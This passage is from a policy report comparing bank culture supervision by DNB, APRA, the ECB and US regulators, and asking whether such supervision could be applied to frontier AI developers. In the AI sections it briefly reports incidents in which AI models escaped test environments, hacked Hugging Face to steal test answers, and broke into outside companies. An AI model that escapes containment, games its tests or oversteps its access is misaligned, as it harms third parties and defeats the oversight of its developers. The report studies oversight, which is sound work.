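As the last row suggests, a study could be shorter if it counted smaller, more common problems. A study of serious misconduct would probably take even longer than the table shows, because the formula treats every bank-year as independent evidence. ING's misconduct lasted from 2010 to 2016, and those seven years provide much less evidence than misconduct at seven different banks would.

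Misconduct also comes to light late. A researcher who counted criminal settlements at the end of 2015 would have recorded both ING and ABN AMRO as clean. If culture supervision makes employees more willing to report problems, known cases could rise while behaviour improves.

DNB mostly examines banks it is worried about, so the banks it does not examine are a poor comparison group, and more data would not fix this. If the examined banks later have more scandals, the examinations may have failed, or DNB may have correctly identified the riskiest banks.

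### A better way to test it

A supervisor that can't examine every bank at once could decide part of the order by lottery. It would examine urgent cases first and leave them out of the study. It would then pair the remaining banks by size and risk, and draw lots to decide which bank in each pair to examine now and which to examine two years later. The waiting banks would provide a fair comparison with those already examined. A team the size of DNB's could examine 20 banks in less than two years.

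The study would also need to measure outcomes that change faster than the number of scandals. One option is how long serious audit findings stay open, since long delays were a clear sign of trouble at Commonwealth Bank. Suppose findings stay open for 200 days on average, with a standard deviation of 60 days between banks, and that a bank's figure before the study explains about half of the variation between banks afterwards. A study with 20 banks in each group could then reliably detect an improvement of about 40 days. The ECB supervises enough banks to form two groups of 50, which would allow the study to detect an improvement of about 25 days.

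Banks could distort this measure by closing findings too early, as Commonwealth Bank did with its money-laundering controls. Outside auditors should therefore recheck a sample of closed findings without knowing which banks the supervisor has already examined. The researchers could also survey staff before and after the supervisor examines their bank.

In such a trial, banks in the waiting group might start improving as soon as they learned an examination was coming, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Faster repairs also would not prove that fewer banks will break the law or fail. But the trial would still be much more informative than asking bankers and supervisors whether they think the programme works.

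DNB could also get some evidence sooner from its old assessments. Many of the first 100 or so are now old enough for later misconduct to have come to light. DNB could give outside experts the original reports without the firms' names, ask them to rank the firms by risk, and compare the ranking with what happened to the firms later. If the worst-ranked firms had more trouble, the examiners were probably picking up real risks. A weak correlation would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the diagnoses were wrong or that DNB had helped the worst firms improve.

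## Should the law let regulators judge culture?

A supervisor can try a method before anyone has proved it works, but needs a legal basis for using it. Many bankers and lawyers doubt that culture supervision has a good one. The law can reasonably let supervisors examine culture and order a bank to fix specific arrangements. The case for letting them penalise a bank simply for having a bad culture is much weaker.

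### What the law requires of a bank

DNB, the ECB and APRA supervise culture under broad duties of sound governance rather than a law against bad culture. The Dutch Financial Supervision Act requires a firm to organise its business so that it runs in a controlled and sound way, and DNB treats behaviour and culture as part of "sound business operations", as Conley and colleagues explain. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to have robust governance, including clear lines of responsibility and adequate internal controls.

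Australia comes closest to imposing a duty about culture itself. Since 2015, APRA's risk management standard, CPS 220, has required a board to form a view of the firm's risk culture, identify desirable changes and make sure the firm acts on them. A board that never looks at its culture clearly breaks this duty, but it is much less clear that a board breaks it by looking carefully and reaching a conclusion APRA disagrees with.

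| | Duty on the firm | What the supervisor can do if the firm falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **DNB** | Run the business in a controlled and sound way | Give binding instructions and impose fines |
| **ECB** | Have robust governance and risk management | Order better governance, require more capital, limit bonuses or remove unsuitable directors |
| **APRA** | Form a view of risk culture and act on it | Require more capital, impose licence conditions or give directions |

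If a chief executive dominates the board, a supervisor could order the bank to give its chief risk officer direct access to the board, hold board sessions without executives and record objections in the minutes, but it can't make the directors less afraid of the chief executive by order.

DNB issues orders only in serious cases. Maijoor, its chair of supervision, prefers to start from a fact about governance. He gave Starling Insights the example of a chief executive who is also the dominant shareholder. This dual role can make staff less willing to speak up, which falls within his remit because it can affect the bank's soundness.

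### Is culture too vague for a legal duty?

People should be able to find out what the law requires before a regulator punishes them. A bank can calculate its capital ratio but has no similar way to check whether its board is open enough, and DNB declines to describe a good culture. One consultant told Conley and colleagues that DNB could not point to any article of law that forbids a dominant chief executive.

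However, banking law has long relied on vague standards. The US Congress let regulators act against "unsafe or unsound" practices without defining the term. Two American regulators, writing in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2026), cite a 1978 appeals court ruling that Congress had left the definition to the regulators' expertise. The same court limited this discretion in the 1981 *Gulf Federal* case. It overturned an order about how a savings association calculated interest, because the practice did not directly threaten the association's finances. The regulator had argued that customers might lose confidence, but the court thought this reasoning would allow supervision without limits.

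Standards like this become clearer as regulators and courts publish decisions that apply them. Few such decisions about culture are published in the Netherlands, because DNB's findings about individual banks are confidential. A Dutch bank's board therefore can't look up what DNB objected to at other banks.

In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo to the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff, Guynn and Williams (2026) set a useful test for examiners' formal criticisms: a typical bank employee must be able to understand what is wrong and what the bank would look like if it were fixed. "The board is complacent" is too vague to pass, but "Members of the audit committee see only summaries of the most serious audit reports" is specific enough, and it describes part of the same problem at Commonwealth Bank.

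Examiners can translate many findings about culture in this way, so the vagueness of "bad culture" is a good argument against penalising it but a poor one against examining it. The translation loses some of the meaning, because a complacent committee can receive the full reports without reading them.

### Are supervisors making law?

Even a clear demand may lack democratic authority. The Dutch parliament passed a law about sound operations, but it is an examiner who decides, in private, that a chief executive should listen more, for example. An in-house lawyer told Conley and colleagues that anyone who wants to change the law has to go to The Hague, where parliament sits. The lawyer said a supervisor that turns broad principles into its own rules is an "unreliable lawmaker". American regulators heard a similar complaint, that examiners' criticisms had moved decisions from public rulemaking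 into private dealings with individual banks.

Legislators cannot foresee every way a bank might be run badly, so it makes sense for them to set a broad duty in law and let a supervisor apply it. Applying the duty is ordinary supervision as long as the supervisor explains why a particular behaviour endangers a particular bank.

DNB mostly persuades banks instead of giving them orders, but banks aren't entirely free to refuse when DNB also decides who may sit on their boards. Publishing detailed expectations would make the process more open but could deepen doubts about the regulator's mandate. Conley and colleagues warn that explicit cultural standards might be a form of stealth regulation, and the ECB's draft guide drew a similar complaint before the ECB withdrew it.

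A better solution is to separate advice from orders. The Federal Reserve distinguishes formal criticisms from "supervisory observations", which are not binding. If European supervisors labelled their culture findings the same way, a board would know which ones it could reject. That would answer most of the objection, provided examiners did not hold a rejection against the bank later.

### Can a bank contest a finding?

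Courts do rule on bank governance. In 2018, the EU's General Court upheld the ECB's refusal to let the chairs of four regional Crédit Agricole banks also run those banks. In 2019, Australia's Federal Court dismissed APRA's case against the financial group IOOF and several of its directors and executives, whom APRA had accused of mishandling conflicts of interest in running pension funds.

In one case, the judges had to interpret the text of a directive, and in the other, the judge had to decide whether particular conduct had breached particular duties. Neither case was about culture, and a judge who had to decide whether directors were afraid of their chief executive would have much less to base the decision on.

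Most culture findings never reach a court. If DNB only talks to a bank's board and takes no formal decision, the bank may have nothing to appeal against. It also can't easily test evidence from confidential interviews, and it has good reason not to sue a supervisor it will have to deal with for decades.

Maijoor told Starling Insights that supervisors sometimes don't dare to act because they may lose in court. He also said that reviews of bank failures typically find that supervisors were not willing enough to act. Stronger rights of appeal would therefore protect banks but might make supervisors slower to act.

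This objection is largely right about informal findings. A supervisor could partly address it by putting each finding in writing, describing the evidence without identifying interviewees, and letting the bank ask for a second opinion from a specialist outside the original team. DNB's peer challenges don't address the objection, because they take place among supervisors and the bank can't respond.

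### Will boards stop judging for themselves?

One banker feared that people would stop thinking and that the supervisor would become responsible for running the bank, since the supervisor decides whether the bank is good or bad. A board that follows a supervisor's advice also has an excuse if the advice fails, and the supervisor has a reason to judge the result leniently because it helped to produce it.

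DNB tried to avoid this. Raaijmakers recalled telling several large banks to stop letting their compliance or personnel departments lead culture programmes, because the chief executive and chief risk officer had to take responsibility for them. CPS 220 likewise requires the board to form its own view. A board's independent judgement isn't always worth protecting, as Commonwealth Bank's board showed when it rated its audit committee so highly.

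Supervisors can limit the danger by asking the board for its diagnosis before presenting their own, and by letting the board choose the remedy. This is harder at a bank in serious trouble, where supervisors may have to give orders, which makes them partly responsible for what happens.

### Precise duties and empty forms

Another worry is that examinations turn into paperwork. One banker told Conley and colleagues that someone could behave terribly and still count as a very good bank manager by submitting every form completely and on time. The banker also thought some banks had become "too small to comply".

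DNB abandoned its early metric partly to avoid this. But the demand for clear legal duties pushes supervisors to describe what they want more precisely, which makes it easier for banks to comply only on paper. Supervisors therefore cannot fully satisfy both lawyers who want exact requirements and bankers who dislike paperwork.

Checking whether a repair lasts is a partial remedy. APRA waited about a year at Commonwealth Bank and Westpac before it removed the last of their add-ons. The Federal Reserve has chosen the opposite. Guynn and Williams tell examiners to close a criticism as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, to rely on the bank's internal auditors where possible, and not to test whether the repair will last. If the problem comes back, the examiners issue a new criticism.

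That is sensible for a missing report or a faulty calculation, but risky for a habit such as deference, which can return years later.

### Why Britain's conduct regulator stopped its review

Some regulators have scaled back their work on culture. Britain's FCA announced a review of bank culture in its plan for 2015–16, then narrowed it to how banks appraise and promote middle managers and how staff speak up. Tracey McDermott, the acting chief executive, closed the review on 19 October 2015, after its first phase. When the news became public at the end of the year, the shadow chancellor called the closure a "huge blow to customers and taxpayers", according to the BBC's *Banking culture inquiry shelved by regulator FCA*.

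In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), McDermott explained that the FCA stopped its work on banking culture because banks differed too much for a general report to be of much use, and because the Banking Standards Board was looking at the same issue. She said the FCA thought it could achieve more by supervising each firm separately. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA responds to FOIA on decision to cease work on banking culture* (2016), the FCA also pointed to the new rules for senior managers.

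These are decent reasons, though the first is less convincing in hindsight. APRA's self-assessments later revealed common weaknesses at firms that differed even more.

Some commentators suspected political pressure, because the government had decided that summer not to reappoint the FCA's chief executive, Martin Wheatley. The Treasury and the FCA's chairman denied any such pressure. In *Freedom of Information* (2016), a reply to an information request, the FCA stated that it had not consulted any outside body and that nobody had drafted a report. In a later reply, the FCA (2016) disclosed that in September it had shared with PRA staff a draft paper proposing to stop the review, and that they had not commented. Neither reply contains evidence of Treasury involvement. The FCA gave up a public comparison of banks but continued to work on culture with individual firms.

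### The American turn towards financial risk

American regulators have gone further and changed what examiners may demand, because they think supervision had drifted away from financial risks. A week spent examining how a board behaves leaves less time to examine the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank and several other large banks failed in 2023 after depositors reacted to their weak finances, and the regulators cite these failures as a reason to concentrate on financial weaknesses.

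| Date | Regulator | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Federal Reserve | Examiners should put material financial risks ahead of processes and documentation |
| April 2026 | Federal Reserve | A formal criticism on safety grounds requires significant financial harm, or a significant probability of it |
| May 2026 | A council of financial regulators | Proposal to end the special weight of the management rating in a bank's overall rating |
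| November 2026 | Two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC | An "unsafe or unsound" practice must be imprudent, and must have materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely to harm them or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk |

Aiken and Williams announced the first of these changes in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025). They did not want examiners to be "distracted" by procedures that pose no material risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen the focus of supervision, not to narrow it (Federal Reserve (2025)). Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, cautioned against narrowing oversight, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025).

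Examiners can still look at culture and offer non-binding observations. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine Unsafe or Unsound Practices* points out that the agencies' rule leaves standards of prudent risk management and examiners' discretion over ratings unchanged. But an American examiner who finds a board afraid of its chief executive will seldom be able to require the board to change.

The financial threshold is high for a large bank. Guynn and Williams regard harm as clearly significant if a loss would leave the bank less than well capitalised, or if the bank would quickly lose a large amount of cash. A penalty the size of Commonwealth Bank's A$700 million money-laundering penalty would have used less than a tenth of ANZ's A$9 billion surplus in 2025. A weakness that led to such a penalty might therefore not count as a financial threat, although examiners could still act on the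 breach of law.

The word "likely" in the new rule is also a problem because the definition gives no time period. Suppose a bank's habits give it a 5% chance of failing each year. Failure is unlikely in any single year, but more likely than not over 14 years (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). Some commenters warned that if supervisors wait until harm is likely, they will often be too late to prevent it.

The OCC and FDIC did accept a related argument for leaving individuals out of the new definition, which was that one person's misconduct rarely threatens a large bank's finances. Under the original proposal, someone could have made reckless loans at a large bank without consequences and then done the same at a small one. A bad culture in one division of a large bank raises much the same problem, since it can do real damage without endangering the whole bank.

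The evidence for the American changes is mixed. In the May proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), the regulators found that the management rating had influenced banks' overall ratings more than any other component. They also acknowledged research showing that the existing ratings provide information about bank failure beyond what balance sheets provide. That research doesn't show how much of the extra information comes from the management rating, but it is a reason to be cautious about reducing that rating's weight.

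The regulators also proposed to stop listing two factors in the management rating: depth of management and succession, and how a bank responds to auditors and supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank's lack of a chief risk officer would have counted under the first, and Commonwealth Bank's three failed audits under the second. But the regulators also asked for views on whether the rating should consider one person's dominance of the board, so they have not ruled out looking at behaviour.

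The distraction argument is strongest against examiners who pursue trivial faults, as Maijoor has seen Dutch supervisors do too. It is weaker against a specialist team as small as DNB's. A supervisor can keep such a team on relevant subjects by requiring it to explain how each behaviour could lead to serious losses or lawbreaking. The team would not have to show that the harm is already likely. A finding that the chief risk officer's warnings about interest rates don't reach the board would meet that requirement even while the bank was still profitable.

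## Do AI developers meet the conditions that culture supervision needs?

Experience with banks suggests eight conditions for supervising culture. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them, meet several of these conditions in part but hardly any as fully as banks do. The biggest gaps are in access and sanctions. No regulator appears to have a standing right to question developers' staff and watch their boards at work, or a penalty it can raise and lower like a capital add-on.

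### Eight conditions from banking

Culture examiners work from what people say and do. DNB's teams interviewed directors and sat in on board meetings, and the Commonwealth Bank panel also read thousands of documents. A regulator therefore needs a legal mandate to gather this evidence before anyone has proved a breach. It also needs a sanction short of closing the firm, because few boards will believe a regulator that can only threaten closure.

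DNB's psychologists relied on colleagues who dealt with each bank all year and knew its business. An AI regulator would likewise need ordinary supervisors who understand the technology before psychologists could add much. It also helps a regulator to have similar firms to compare. APRA did not learn that Commonwealth Bank's weaknesses were common until it asked 36 other firms to examine themselves, and those firms could do so properly because APRA had published a detailed account of what went wrong at the bank.

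Someone in the firm must be responsible for each risk. At Commonwealth Bank, nobody was responsible for the anti-money-laundering processes, and three damning audits did not get them fixed. Employees must also be able to talk to examiners without their words being published in a newspaper or used in a lawsuit. Examiners need some distance from politicians and from the industry, where they may later work. Two of DNB's early psychologists went on to work for banks.

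Supervision can start before some of these conditions are met. DNB compared banks very little and built up its expertise as it went along. But an examination can't achieve much without access, a usable sanction and confidentiality.

| Condition | How banking met it | Frontier AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate with access to people and meetings | Broad duties of sound governance; supervisors interview staff and observe boards | Partly: the EU can demand information and test models; US access depends mostly on investigations and voluntary arrangements |
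| Sanction short of closure | Capital add-ons, undertakings and licence conditions | Partly: fines, and EU powers to restrict a model |
| Examiners who know behaviour and the technology | Psychologists working with year-round bank supervisors | Barely: some technical experts, but no known culture team |
| Enough comparable firms | Dozens in Australia, about 110 under the ECB | No: perhaps three to six in the US |
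| Failures that firms report and others learn from | A published inquiry, court settlements and fines | Partly: companies have published serious incidents, often by choice |
| Named risk roles | Three lines, plus accountability laws in Britain and Australia | Partly: the EU's code asks for them, without personal penalties |
| Confidentiality | Supervisors keep most findings about single banks secret | Largely, on paper: EU and Californian rules protect much of what developers submit |
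| Independence from politics and industry | Specialised regulators, though not free from political pressure | Weak: the enforcers are the European Commission, an elected attorney general and the US administration |

### What regulators can ask to see

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman also mentioned withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases.

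Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after it gained these powers. The requests deal with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into other organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

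Those topics concern models and safeguards. A culture examiner would also want to know who suspected that a test environment was insecure, whether they told anyone, and how their manager reacted. Emails and minutes can show part of this, but the examiner would need interviews to learn the rest.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies inside a company's laboratory. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about models that escape from testing. Lawyers mentioned in Constantin's report say that an exemption for research puts testing outside the Act. One of the OpenAI models involved was already public, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident. If the lawyers are right, though, the EU could examine how a company behaves when it releases a model but not while it is building one.

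California relies on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The law does not give officials the right to interview employees or attend meetings.

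A developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so the framework works a little like an enforceable undertaking that the company wrote alone. The watchdog Midas Project alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). An official can check whether a document is missing without visiting the company, but it is harder to find out whether managers discouraged anyone from writing it.

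California can get more through an investigation. At the end of September, its attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena about incidents involving the company's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But a subpoena comes after something has gone wrong, and employees who may become witnesses in a lawsuit have good reason to say as little as possible.

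SB 53's computing threshold is another weakness, because a capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. Culture supervision needs a similar approach, because a company's habit of ignoring bad news can affect every model it makes.

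New York and Illinois also have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a less voluntary system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria.

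The American government can therefore inspect a model and sometimes stop it, but it is examining the product rather than the company's culture. A model can pass its tests even if the company's employees are afraid to report faults, and those employees will also build the next model.

Developers can share sensitive material with outsiders when they want to. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of an Anthropic risk report, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This is a useful precedent for sharing material in confidence, but METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent.

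### Risk culture in the European code

The EU already has a text that asks AI developers to look after their risk culture. Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The code gives examples of what that looks like:

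- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about serious risks.
- The people who assess risks are independent enough to judge them without bias, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that employees are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them.
- Employees use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
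- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities.

A bank supervisor would recognise nearly all of this. The survey indicator closely resembles APRA's questions about speaking up and has the same flaw, that frightened employees may not answer. It is weaker than APRA's questions in one respect, because the developer can run the survey itself. The list contains only examples, so a company could meet the measure in other ways.

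Measure 8.1 is more concrete and reproduces the three lines almost exactly. A company can satisfy it by making heads of research or product responsible for the risks their work creates, and having an executive who runs neither research nor product monitor those risks. Someone such as a head of internal audit then checks the system, and a board committee or another independent body oversees it. Unlike the British regime, the code doesn't expose the named executives to personal fines or bans.

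The AI Office can ask signatories to show how they made key decisions about risk. These measures give it a reasonable starting point for culture supervision, but it seems to lack people who could judge signatories' answers. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, though no AI regulator appears to have recruited organisational psychologists.

### Do developers report their failures?

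AI developers report some incidents. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The best-known case began when its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

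Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*). Nobody had noticed at the time. APRA wanted its self-assessments to produce this kind of learning, and here it happened without a regulator having to ask for it.

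Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public knows about these hacks only because the companies disclosed them. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI developers, but the point is fair, because a company that disclosed nothing would look safer than one that published 19 incidents. A supervisor with access to internal records could correct for that.

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but three of its four categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test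 designed to provoke such deception. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the hack.

The European code is broader. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they learn that their model was involved, and must later provide a root cause analysis. But the code defines that analysis mainly in technical terms: what the model did, which inputs led to it, and which safeguards failed. Culture examiners would need a different account, including who had warned about the safeguards and what happened to the warning. The code could require this within the existing kinds of incident report.

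### What could replace a capital add-on?

APRA can raise, halve or remove a capital add-on while the bank keeps operating, and the capital also absorbs losses. Extra capital would help much less at an AI developer, because money in reserve doesn't stop a model from escaping and could not compensate for the worst harms.

The legal scholar Peter Wills, who has made the most detailed case for supervising these companies, proposes different powers. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, he suggests that the law prohibit activities such as training very large models unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could then delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

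Delay is the most obvious substitute, and a regulator can easily count it in days. The cost of a day varies enormously, however, because it depends on how close the competition is. Suppose a regulator holds back a model for 30 days and no rival changes its plans:

| Developer's lead over its closest rival | Share of the lead it loses | Position when it releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 25% | 90 days ahead |
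| 60 days | 50% | 30 days ahead |
| 30 days | 100% | Level |
| 10 days | 100% | 20 days behind |

The effect of the same penalty ranges from inconvenient to disastrous, depending on the company. It is lightest for the developer that is furthest ahead, which may also have the most dangerous model. By contrast, an add-on of A$500 million costs each major Australian bank a broadly similar amount, which APRA can estimate in advance.

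Another difficulty is that a delay puts pressure on a developer only when it has something to release, whereas an add-on affects a bank every day. A delay also deprives customers of the model, including any security improvements. The most serious problem is that the developer can go on using an unreleased model internally, so a delay may not reduce the risk that worried the regulator.

Limiting how developers use their own models internally would deal with that risk directly. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the most serious dangers are likely to arise when developers use their newest models for their own AI research. A regulator could forbid that use, restrict it to a few teams or cap its computing power, then relax the limit as the company fixed its weaknesses.

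In principle, that can be as gradual as an add-on, but to enforce it the regulator would have to see detailed logs and decide whether, for example, an engineer asking a model to repair some code counts as research. Nobody has a formula for converting a weakness in culture into a percentage of computing power. APRA has no precise formula for culture either, but its add-ons use a unit that banks and investors already understand. A strict limit could also take good models away from safety staff.

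Fines are easier to calculate. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that SB 53 covers in full. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover would be $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. But a fine punishes a past breach, and the company doesn't get the money back if its managers later start listening to bad news.

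Compulsory liability insurance comes closer to an add-on, because an insurer could charge a badly run company more until it improved. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends it so that insurers risk their own capital on their judgement. Insurers would struggle to set the price at first, though, because, as Freedman and Hadfield note, they have no trusted outside basis for assessing catastrophic AI risks.

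The enforceable undertaking would be the easiest tool to transfer to AI developers. It needs a company's promise, an independent reviewer and a court, but no capital requirement. At the Australian banks, the work it created may also have worried boards more than the capital add-on did. A regulator could combine an undertaking with a moderate limit on a developer's internal use of its models, and delay a release only when the model itself is unsafe to release.

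### Few companies, moving fast

The small number of frontier developers makes close supervision affordable. The LessWrong essay counts three to six such companies in the US and notes that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, six developers would need 90 to 120 supervisors. The industry could pay for them through fees, as banks often do.

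A culture team could be much smaller. A Dutch examination takes ten to thirteen months of one expert's time, so examining six developers every year would take about five to six and a half full-time experts. A team of 13 could examine each of them about twice a year.

The same small number makes the findings harder to interpret. APRA sorted banks into quartiles for each part of its survey, which would be meaningless with five companies. If a regulator published "common themes" from five examinations, readers could guess which company each theme came from, so the regulator would have to choose between publishing lessons and protecting its sources. It also couldn't use counts of serious failures to prove that the examinations worked, because there are far too few firms. Supervisors could draw comparisons with other dangerous industries, as the Commonwealth Bank panel did with nuclear power and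 aviation, but people in those industries agree much more than AI developers do about what safe operation looks like.

Having few companies also makes supervisors more likely to be captured, which means they start to serve the industry's interests. Examiners who see the same few managers every month may come to share their outlook, and the companies can offer them far higher salaries. The LessWrong essay lists remedies from Wills, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining one they have supervised. With so few developers, a waiting period would close off most of the jobs an examiner is best qualified for, so the regulator would have to pay well to recruit anyone.

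Speed is the more serious objection. Commonwealth Bank needed more than four years to get rid of its add-on, and ANZ has had one for more than seven. AI changes a great deal in that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. A regulator that took APRA's approach could still be checking a repair plan when the models the plan was meant to make safe were several generations old.

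That is a bigger problem for the timetable of culture supervision than for the idea. A company's habits can outlast its models. At Commonwealth Bank, nobody took ownership of the collateral system for at least eight years, while much else changed. A company that dismisses warnings about one model will probably dismiss them about the next. If the technology moves too fast for detailed rules, knowing how the company handles surprises becomes more valuable.

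Speed does change how a supervisor should examine a company. Two months of interviews and a long argument about the report would be too slow for a warning about a model the company is already using. An AI supervisor would need to stay in frequent contact with the company, make short follow-up visits, and give it weeks to fix specific faults, such as a safety team that can't reach the board. Deeper habits would still take years to change, and a regulator could not safely let a company keep building more powerful models on the promise that its culture would catch up.

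*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. That is plausible for ordinary supervision of safeguards and incidents, but the last condition is difficult to meet for culture, because nobody has shown that examining culture prevents serious failures, even after more than 15 years of doing so in banking.

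## Who could examine an AI developer's culture, and how?

Four kinds of institution could examine an AI developer's culture: a government supervisor, private verifiers licensed by the government, a self-regulatory body under government supervision, or a protected oversight team inside the company. Most proposals for such bodies focus on testing models and checking safety procedures, so their value for examining culture depends on practical details, such as whether examiners can talk to staff in private.

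Published documents are not enough to assess an AI developer's culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's safety framework 50% for risk culture, citing the framework's mention of employee surveys. But the quoted passage is about asking staff to predict progress in AI, and their answers would not show whether they feel able to report a problem. The framework scored 75% for speak-up culture because xAI promises in it to protect whistleblowers, but only employees know whether they trust that promise.

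*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its safety culture. One reason is that auditors need to know who wrote a document, and under what incentives, before deciding how far to trust it.

| | Government supervisor | Licensed verifier | Self-regulatory body | Internal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The developer | The industry, possibly through a levy on computing providers | The developer, from a protected fund |
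| **Who appoints** | The government | The developer, from a licensed list | Mostly independent board members, with industry's agreement | Management, with the board's approval |
| **What it may see** | Whatever the law allows, possibly including meetings | Records, staff and systems | Practices from training to monitoring after release | Potentially everything, if the board insists |
| **Whom it can compel** | The company and its staff | Nobody directly, but the government can fine a company that refuses access | Member companies | Nobody, but it can go to the board |
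| **Can it examine behaviour?** | Yes, with the right staff | Through interviews, but its right to attend meetings is unclear | Yes, but rivals sit on its board | Yes, but it belongs to the culture it examines |

### A government supervisor

A government supervisor would be the closest equivalent to DNB or APRA. The law could let it question staff, attend meetings and order changes.

A supervisor would find it difficult to be politically independent in the United States. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. If a supervisor criticised the culture of a company that had quarrelled with the White House, outsiders would have trouble knowing whether to believe the criticism.

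Pay is the other obstacle. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't usually let civil servants earn that much. But the industry could easily afford it. Six developers might need 120 supervisors, and paying each of them $1 million would cost $120 million a year. The top tier of the bill discussed next covers companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so six such companies would spend an average of at least $20 billion a year. The supervisors' pay would be 0.6% of that minimum, and psychologists would cost less than engineers.

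### Licensed private verifiers

The most detailed American proposal for private verifiers is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

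The verifier would assess the company's governance as well as its safeguards, and would cover models that the company uses only internally. It would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. A company that refused access to records or staff could be fined up to $1 million a day.

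These powers would allow interviews and a staff survey. The bill doesn't mention observing meetings, although a verifier could argue that it reasonably needs to observe them. The bill leaves the Commerce Department to decide when a company must correct a weakness. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model directly only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a weakness such as a timid release committee would seldom meet that standard.

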